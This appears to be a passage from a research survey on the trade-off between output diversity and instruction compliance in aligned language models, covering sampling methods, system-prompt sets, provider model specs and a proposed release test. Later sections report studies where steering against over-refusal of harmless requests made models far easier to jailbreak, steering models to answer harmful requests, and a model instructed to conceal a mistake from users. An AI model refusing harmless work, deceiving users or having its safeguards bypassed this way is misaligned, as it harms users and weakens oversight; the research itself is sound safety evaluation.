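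The tests on mathematics and explicit constraints are more directly relevant to compliance. On grade-school mathematics problems, BACo gave more varied solutions than the aligned model at the same accuracy. Over part of its range, its chance of solving a problem at least once in ten attempts stayed around 90%, but that is a more lenient standard than being right each time. On IFEval, which tests explicit constraints, BACo's replies were also more varied than the aligned model's at equal scores.

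Adding variety may have lowered BACo's pass rate even where it equals the aligned model's. The aligned model's curve comes from varying its temperature, and BACo's comes from varying γ. A BACo setting can be more varied than an aligned model with the same pass rate and still have a lower pass rate than the aligned model at its best setting. The IFEval diversity scores also cover all replies, including those that break a constraint.

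One example from the paper shows replies getting shorter at high thresholds. Asked to "Tell me a story in five sentences about a girl and her dog," the aligned model wrote five sentences, not counting an introductory line. With a simpler version of the switching rule, the combined system also wrote five at γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.3, but only four at 0.6 and three at 0.9. Wang and colleagues describe early stopping as a typical failure at high thresholds and suggest detecting short replies and starting again.

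BACo runs two models, so it takes more time and memory than the aligned model alone. On one graphics processor, it took 22.9 seconds per reply, compared with 9.8, and used 29.2 gigabytes of memory, compared with 15.1. It also requires the base model's weights, which rules out most commercial models.

### Temperature and other sampling settings

Raising the temperature takes no extra work, so other methods are worthwhile only if they do better. In the STARS experiments, the unsteered Gemma model reached its highest line coverage, 12.5%, at a temperature of 1.8, where 76% of its tests had valid syntax. STARS reached 40% coverage with 80% valid syntax at a temperature of 0.4. STARS did not combine well with a high temperature. At a temperature of 2, its coverage was only 16.5%, and 58% of its tests had valid syntax.

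Herrmann, Alcaide and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Token Divergence*, added a control separate from temperature for models with a small extra network that predicts the next token using much less computation. A negative setting moves probability away from tokens the small network predicts easily, and a positive setting moves it towards them. If the full model gives two tokens probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the small network gives each 50%, a setting of −0.1 changes the probabilities to about 83% and 17%.

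A language model judged stories that a 7-billion-parameter model wrote at seven settings. A setting of −0.1 scored best on ten criteria, including overall impression and adherence to instructions, while ordinary decoding scored best on six, including coherence. The experiment suggests that a story can be slightly less predictable and still follow its prompt as well. But the judge scored stories one at a time, so the experiment did not measure variety across repeated samples. In the 80–20 example, the split becomes more uneven. Herrmann and colleagues found no clear improvement on reasoning tasks.

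### Asking for several answers

An operator can also ask for many answers in one reply. This lets the model avoid answers it has already given, and the list can include alternatives to the typical answer that a single reply tends to give. Verbalized sampling also asks the model for the probability of each answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". The software then draws one joke from the list, weighted by the stated probabilities.

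Asking the model for probabilities may add little variety. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers, using simple questions that have many valid answers. With up to 100 answers allowed, the plain request covered 92.8% of the possibilities for GPT-4o and 92.4% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, while the original verbalized sampling prompt covered 77.6% and 89.3%. Adding a request for probabilities to the plain prompt lowered GPT-4o's coverage only to 87.2% and raised Llama's slightly, to 93.8%, so the wording and placement of the prompt account for part of the gap.

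In November 2026, Chen and colleagues compared several of these methods, along with their own, which uses a set of system prompts. They tested three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on four kinds of creative task. A judge model scored quality, diversity and novelty from 1 to 5. It scored novelty relative to the tested model's ordinary replies, so ordinary sampling gets a novelty score of 1 by design.

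| Method | Quality | Diversity | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 3.72 | 1.92 | 1.00 |
| Min-p sampling (drops tokens far less likely than the favourite) | 3.75 | 1.78 | 1.22 |
| Verbalized sampling | 2.35 | 2.38 | 3.67 |
| Asking again for a different answer in one conversation | 3.00 | 2.81 | 2.94 |
| Ten system prompts, no search | 3.50 | 2.95 | 3.05 |
| Ten system prompts, after a search | 3.30 | 3.43 | 3.34 |

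A quality score of 3 means a competent reply that does the task. Verbalized sampling averaged below 3, so much of its novelty probably came from replies that no user would want. Larger models might handle its more complicated format better.

### A set of system prompts

Chen and colleagues propose drawing one of ten system prompts at random for each reply. Each prompt may still produce a narrow range of answers, but the ranges can differ. If each prompt gives the equivalent of 1.5 equally likely answers, ten prompts together can give at most 15. They reach that limit only if their answers never overlap, so the search is meant to reduce the overlap.

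1. A language model proposes system prompts and revises the most promising ones over several rounds.
2. The software discards prompts whose replies fall below a quality threshold.
3. For each remaining prompt, it estimates how much the model's next-token probabilities differ from those under every prompt already in the set and under the default prompt. It keeps the smallest of these differences.
4. It adds the prompt for which this smallest difference is largest, and repeats the process until the set has ten.

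Using several prompts matters more than the search. Ten prompts without search achieved about two thirds of the gain in diversity with half the loss in quality. An operator who can't run the search, which takes 640 calls to a language model, can therefore get much of the benefit by writing a varied set of prompts.

On mathematics problems, Chen and colleagues raised the number of prompts from one to ten while keeping the number of replies at 20. The average embedding distance between replies rose from 0.071 to 0.101, a gain that did not come from drawing more replies. The replies remained quite similar, as expected when they must all solve the same problem.

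Prompts found by searching on a small model also worked on larger ones. Ten prompts found on Qwen3-1.7B raised the diversity score of Qwen3-32B by 1.28 points and lowered its quality score by 0.11. For another model with 30 billion parameters, diversity rose by 2.62 points and quality fell by 0.45. An operator can use these prompts without access to a model's weights or activations. The quality score covers whether a reply does the task, but Chen and colleagues did not use a program to check explicit constraints. A colourful system prompt could well conflict with a user's word limit.

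### Can an aligned model recover its lost variety?

The Olmo 3 study, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, concludes that the collapse lies in the learned weights, because diversity did not return when a reasoning model skipped its written reasoning. Changes at inference can still make an aligned model more varied. In experiments, both STARS and system prompts raised diversity without changing the weights.

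But even if the weights cause the collapse, it may still be possible to counteract it at inference. The weights determine how likely each reply is for a given input. A different system prompt changes the input, and a steering vector changes the calculation partway through, so either can make the model often give a reply that it almost never gives by default. Karouzos and colleagues tested only one change at inference, skipping the reasoning, which is not designed to increase variety. It still restored most of the embedding distance for summaries of Reddit posts, but greatly reduced their quality.

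The STARS and system-prompt experiments didn't include the base versions of their models, so their results don't show how much of the original variety returned. An aligned model whose diversity score rises from 1.92 to 3.43 might still be far less varied than its base model, or might match it on some tasks.

BACo comes closest to restoring the variety that post-training removed, but it gets that variety from the base model rather than from the aligned model's weights. The poor result with two aligned models suggests that the aligned weights could not have supplied it under the same rule. BACo's success is therefore compatible with the view that the variety was lost from the weights, but the loss need not be permanent for a developer who has kept the base model.

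Training can also increase variety. *PRISM* (2026), a method unrelated to the set of contested questions with the same name, trains a model to produce varied replies on demand. It is based on the premise that post-training data and learned weights can reduce diversity, so changes to decoding may not be enough. CreativeInstruct's training on text from BACo removes the need to run a base model alongside the aligned one, but reduces relevance.

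The evidence supports a narrower claim than the Olmo 3 study's. Changes at inference can make an aligned model's replies more varied, but none of the experiments here that did without the base model restored its level of variety while keeping the aligned model's compliance. Testing whether any method can do so would require running the base model, the aligned model and the aligned model with each method on the same prompts, and counting the distinct replies that satisfy the request.

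## What the trade-off means for deploying aligned models

How much variety a deployed model should give up for compliance depends on what people use it for. Most people who use or build on a model cannot access its activations or weights, so they have fewer ways to adjust the balance.

### Who can steer, and how

Users can change only their own prompts, for example by adding a constraint or asking for ten names in one reply. Application builders also write the system prompt, and many services let them set the temperature. Builders could make replies more varied by rotating through a set of system prompts, as Chen and colleagues did.

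Steering vectors and weight edits require access to the model's internals, so only the provider can use them on a closed model. Anyone with suitable hardware can use them on a model with downloadable weights. Speed need not be an obstacle, since the adapter in *DIAL* kept at least 96% of the model's normal output rate.

### What providers promise

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how its models should behave. It ranks instructions in a chain of command, with OpenAI's own rules first, then developers' instructions, then users'. Developers and users can override most of the guidelines, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced the February 2025 version. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, supports the chain of command by arguing that OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained models to obey only the instructions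 it considered good for society.

Ranking system prompts above user requests can limit variety. In one of OpenAI's test cases, the system prompt allows only one haiku per reply, and the user asks for three romantic haiku to choose from. A reply complies only if it contains one haiku. The user can still get a choice by asking repeatedly, but only if the haiku differ.

OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec several times. The OpenAI *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an August update that clarified, among other things, how models should handle false premises. An October revision reorganised the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces that announcement. The February 2025 version also included a rule to "present perspectives from any point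 of an opinion spectrum", though its wording may have changed since. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists it among the user-level rules.

*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, January 2026) sets up a similar hierarchy. Operators (the companies and developers who build on Claude) can adjust its behaviour within Anthropic's limits, and users can adjust it within the operator's. If operator and user instructions conflict, Claude should usually follow the operator, but it should always be willing to tell users what it cannot help with. Anthropic also warns against reading requests too literally, since someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several options.

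Claude should offer balanced perspectives on contested topics by default, but operators can turn this off, for example to provide one-sided arguments for debate practice. Anthropic chose this default because Claude talks with so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society as a whole. One concern it names is "homogenization of views". Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as intended because training is imperfect.

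These commitments concern the content of each reply. None of them promises that ten replies to the same prompt will differ.

### What failure costs in different uses

| Use | Cost of a reply that breaks the request | Cost of replies that are too alike |
|---|---|---|
| Data extraction, applying policy rules | High, because a wrong record or decision may go unnoticed | None if the replies are correct |
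| Ideas and fiction | Low, because a person can discard it | High, because the person has fewer options |
| Contested questions | Varies with the request | High if many people get the same one-sided answer |
| Synthetic data | Low if a program can detect the failure | High, because no filter can add missing variety |

For tasks with one correct output, even a small failure rate matters at scale. If a company extracts data from 10,000 invoices with a 98% pass rate, it gets 200 bad records. Checks need to cover content as well as format, since strong steering can perfect the format while ruining the answers, as SpotLight did with mathematics problems in JSON. Disagreement between repeated runs can flag a doubtful record for a person to check. Steering that makes the runs agree removes this warning, even when the record is wrong.

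When a model is used to generate ideas, the variety of its replies may matter more than their average quality. In *Creativity Benchmark*, Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025) tested 16 models on marketing briefs for 100 brands. In 11,012 blind comparisons by 678 practitioners, the models were so close that the top one would beat the bottom one only about 61% of the time. They differed more clearly in variety. With ten replies per brief at temperature 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the most varied replies, while Grok 3 Beta and two Llama models tended to repeat themselves. A marketing team could reasonably choose between such models on variety, although the diversity score does not account for whether replies kept to the briefs' word limits.

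Response diversity also determines how similar different people's replies are. If 1,000 people each send the same prompt in a fresh conversation, the replies they get vary as much as 1,000 replies to one person would. Using different products may help only a little, since *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* found nearly as much similarity between models as within one. But some combinations of models help more than others. Bhat and colleagues found that a Mistral model's replies differed little from each other but a lot from other models' replies, so adding it to a group would make the group's replies more varied.

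Both studies measured models' replies but not how people use them. People could make their finished work more varied than the replies by wording their requests differently, adding personal details, and editing or rejecting suggestions, or they might just accept the first suggestion. Comparing the finished work of people with and without access to a model would directly measure homogenisation among users.

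More response diversity may not be the right remedy on contested questions, where the Olmo 3 models lost most of their variety in post-training. If a model argues for one side of a dispute in half its replies and for the other side in the rest, its replies vary a lot, but each user gets only one side, chosen at random. A model that gives everyone the same fair summary of both sides has no response diversity, yet it informs each user better. Operators should therefore count the positions within each reply, which is closer to what Anthropic means by balanced perspectives. However, if every user gets the same summary, they all miss any argument it omits.

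For synthetic data, variety matters more than a high pass rate, provided that a program can recognise failures. At a pass rate of 50%, a developer can generate twice as many examples and discard the half that fail. If the check is unreliable, bad examples enter the training data, and probably nobody reads them. A developer should therefore test the model trained on the data, even after using Deshpande and colleagues' tuning rule to choose the steering strength.

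### A release test

The following test works for any kind of steering, including a change of system prompt.

1. Collect prompts from real use and set half of them aside. Fix the temperature, the maximum length and everything else except the steering.
2. Choose a compliance floor, the lowest acceptable pass rate, before seeing any results.
3. At several steering strengths, including zero, draw the same number of replies to every prompt, each in a fresh conversation.
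4. Check every reply against the request, using a program where possible and a judge model otherwise. Have people check a sample of the judge's decisions.
5. Reject every strength with a pass rate below the floor.
6. From the remaining strengths, choose the one with the most diversity among compliant replies, comparing equal numbers of replies per prompt.
7. Confirm the choice on the prompts set aside in step 1.

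If the product also needs a particular trait, such as a brand's tone of voice, the developer should set a separate minimum for target adherence.

Suppose a travel company steers its assistant towards lesser-known destinations. It draws 20 replies to each of 50 prompts and sets the compliance floor at 90%. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Strength λ | Pass rate | Distinct answers in all 20 replies | Distinct answers in 10 compliant replies |
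|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 96% | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 93% | 7.5 | 4.8 |
| 1.5 | 86% | 9.2 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 61% | 12.4 | 4.2 |

The company should choose λ = 1. If it counted distinct answers across all replies, it would choose λ = 2, where much of the apparent variety comes from failures. If it counted only compliant replies but set no minimum compliance rate, it would choose λ = 1.5, where replies break the request twice as often as at λ = 1 for a small gain in variety. For data extraction, the minimum might be 99%. Every setting in the table would then fail, including the unsteered model, so the developer would need a better prompt or a different model.

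A program that detects failures could have the model retry. At λ = 1.5, one retry would raise the pass rate from 86% to 98% if attempts failed independently, and the company would generate 14% more replies. That would make λ = 1.5 the best choice. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a model that fails a prompt once is more likely to fail it again.

This clustering of failures also makes the pass rates less certain than they look. With 1,000 independent replies, the 95% margin of error around 93% would be about 1.6 percentage points. If each prompt either always passed or always failed, the company would have only 50 independent results, and the margin would be about 7 points. Adding prompts therefore reduces the uncertainty more than drawing more replies to each one.

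An average compliance score can also hide the fact that steering makes a model violate a particular constraint, as it did for Gemma-2-9B in the *DIAL* experiments. Setting a separate minimum score for each of the most important constraints would reveal these failures.

For creative work, people, rather than models, should judge the quality of outputs from the last few candidate settings. Bhat and colleagues found that three model judges agreed only weakly and inconsistently with practitioners' rankings.

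### Side effects that the test can miss

A steering setting can pass the release test and still change behaviour that isn't measured by diversity or compliance, as can happen when steering is used to reduce unnecessary refusals. Aligned models sometimes refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a request for help making a realistic prop knife for a play, so steering them to refuse less can improve compliance.

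Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, did this with four open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They chose the strength that best combined answering harmless requests with refusing harmful ones. They then repeated the harmful requests with jailbreaks, texts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Harmless requests answered | Safe replies to harmful requests | Safe replies to harmful requests with jailbreaks |
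|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 84% | 97% | 55% |
| Difference between average activations | 92% | 93% | 27% |
| Linear probe (direction from a classifier) | 94% | 87% | 25% |
| Partial orthogonalisation | 93% | 94% | 30% |

Partial orthogonalisation removes the part of the steering direction that overlaps with refusal of harmful requests. The first two columns show that the model then answers more harmless requests and is almost as safe as before on harmful ones. With jailbreaks, however, its share of safe replies falls by nearly half. The other three models also become easier to jailbreak, with losses of 5 to 18 percentage points depending on the model and method.

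Goyal and Daumé found that jailbreaks make the model's activations for harmful requests more like those for harmless ones. This probably explains why a vector that makes the model more likely to answer harmless requests also makes it more likely to answer jailbroken harmful ones. Developers could tune the steering on known jailbreaks, but this might not protect against new ones.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, looked for side effects more broadly. They steered three open models, also with 2 to 8 billion parameters, to answer harmful requests, hallucinate less or show less bias. They tested each model on 17 data sets and summarised the unintended changes as "entanglement":

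E = √( (1/n) × Σ (steered score − original score)² )

The sum covers the n data sets outside the steering target. Squaring the changes prevents gains from cancelling losses, but the average can still hide a serious problem on one data set. If one of 16 scores changes by 20 points and the others stay the same, E is only 5.

Reasoning scores barely changed. The largest side effects were in moral and political judgments and in social behaviours, such as sycophancy and encouraging users to prolong a conversation. Steering models to answer harmful requests consistently worsened both social behaviours. The direction of a side effect could also depend on the model. When Siu and colleagues steered models to contradict a supplied text less often, Gemma-2-2B's political answers moved to the left and Llama-3.1-8B's to the right. Testing one model is therefore not enough to show that the same kind of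 steering is safe for another.

Conditional steering applies the vector only when the prompt meets a learned condition. It usually gave a better balance between the intended effect and side effects, but did not always prevent serious side effects. Conditional steering against contradictions left Llama-3.1-8B partly jailbroken and much more biased. Conditional steering also worked poorly for reducing bias, probably because the test prompts resembled the ordinary prompts used to set the condition.

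*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) points out that *SteeringSafety* does not measure coherence. Some of the changes could therefore come from incoherent text rather than a change in the model's judgments.

Before release, developers should compare the steered model with the unsteered one on jailbreaks, sycophancy and political questions, and look at each result separately. These tests matter even when the steering is unrelated to safety, because the side effects reported by Siu and colleagues often had no obvious connection to the steering target.

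### Long conversations

Most steering experiments score a single reply. In a conversation, each steered reply becomes part of the input for the next, so side effects can build up. Herbster and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.3-70B. They used a system prompt to instruct the model to conceal a mistake or to be dismissive, then steered it towards honesty or compassion, respectively. Steering succeeded if it overrode the operator's instruction, which a provider might want if an operator told a model to deceive its users. An unsteered copy of the model played the user in 20 five-turn conversations about the mistake and 40 ten-turn conversations in which the user was in distress.

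They compared uniform steering, which treats every token alike, with two methods that act only on tokens on the wrong side of a boundary between, for example, honest and dishonest activations. One moves all of these tokens to the same target value, and the other reflects them across the boundary. If a token's position along the steering direction is ρ and the boundary is at m, the reflection method changes the position to

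ρ′ = ρ + 2α(m − ρ) if ρ < m, and ρ′ = ρ otherwise

With m = 4 and α = 1, a token at 1 moves to 7, a token at 3.9 moves to 4.1, and a token at 5 does not move. The method makes large changes only where the model is far from the desired behaviour.

All three methods restored honesty and compassion across the conversations. Uniform steering produced the most repetition, both in sentences that closely resembled earlier ones and in repeated four-word phrases. The reflection method produced the least, and in the honesty conversations it produced about as little as an unsteered model with an honest system prompt. In the ten-turn conversations, coherence declined under uniform steering but not under the other two methods.

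Repetition within a conversation is different from low response diversity, since conversations can each be repetitive and still differ from one another. Repetition still matters to someone who asks an assistant for another suggestion and gets the previous one again. Developers of chat products should therefore run the release test on whole conversations as well as single replies. They should include real users where possible, because people may behave differently from a copy of the model, and many conversations last longer than ten turns.

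### From open models to commercial products

The evidence on side effects comes from small open models. Siu and colleagues repeated some tests on Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and the methods ranked much as they had on the 7-billion-parameter version. That range is too narrow to predict how the largest commercial models would behave. Most measurements of diversity and compliance under activation steering also come from models with at most 14 billion parameters. Exceptions include the conversation experiments and the study of low-resource languages, which both used 70-billion-parameter models.

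The evidence on commercial models is mostly about their ordinary replies and how they respond to prompts. Outsiders cannot test steering vectors on these models, or tell from the replies alone whether a provider is already using one. Goyal and Daumé cite a 2024 study published by Anthropic in which steering with sparse-autoencoder features could reduce a model's capabilities, but this does not establish that Anthropic uses such steering in its products.

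Customers can still run the release test on a commercial model, because it requires only the model's replies. Instead of varying λ, they can vary the system prompt, from no added instruction to progressively stronger wording, and check the results against the same compliance floor.
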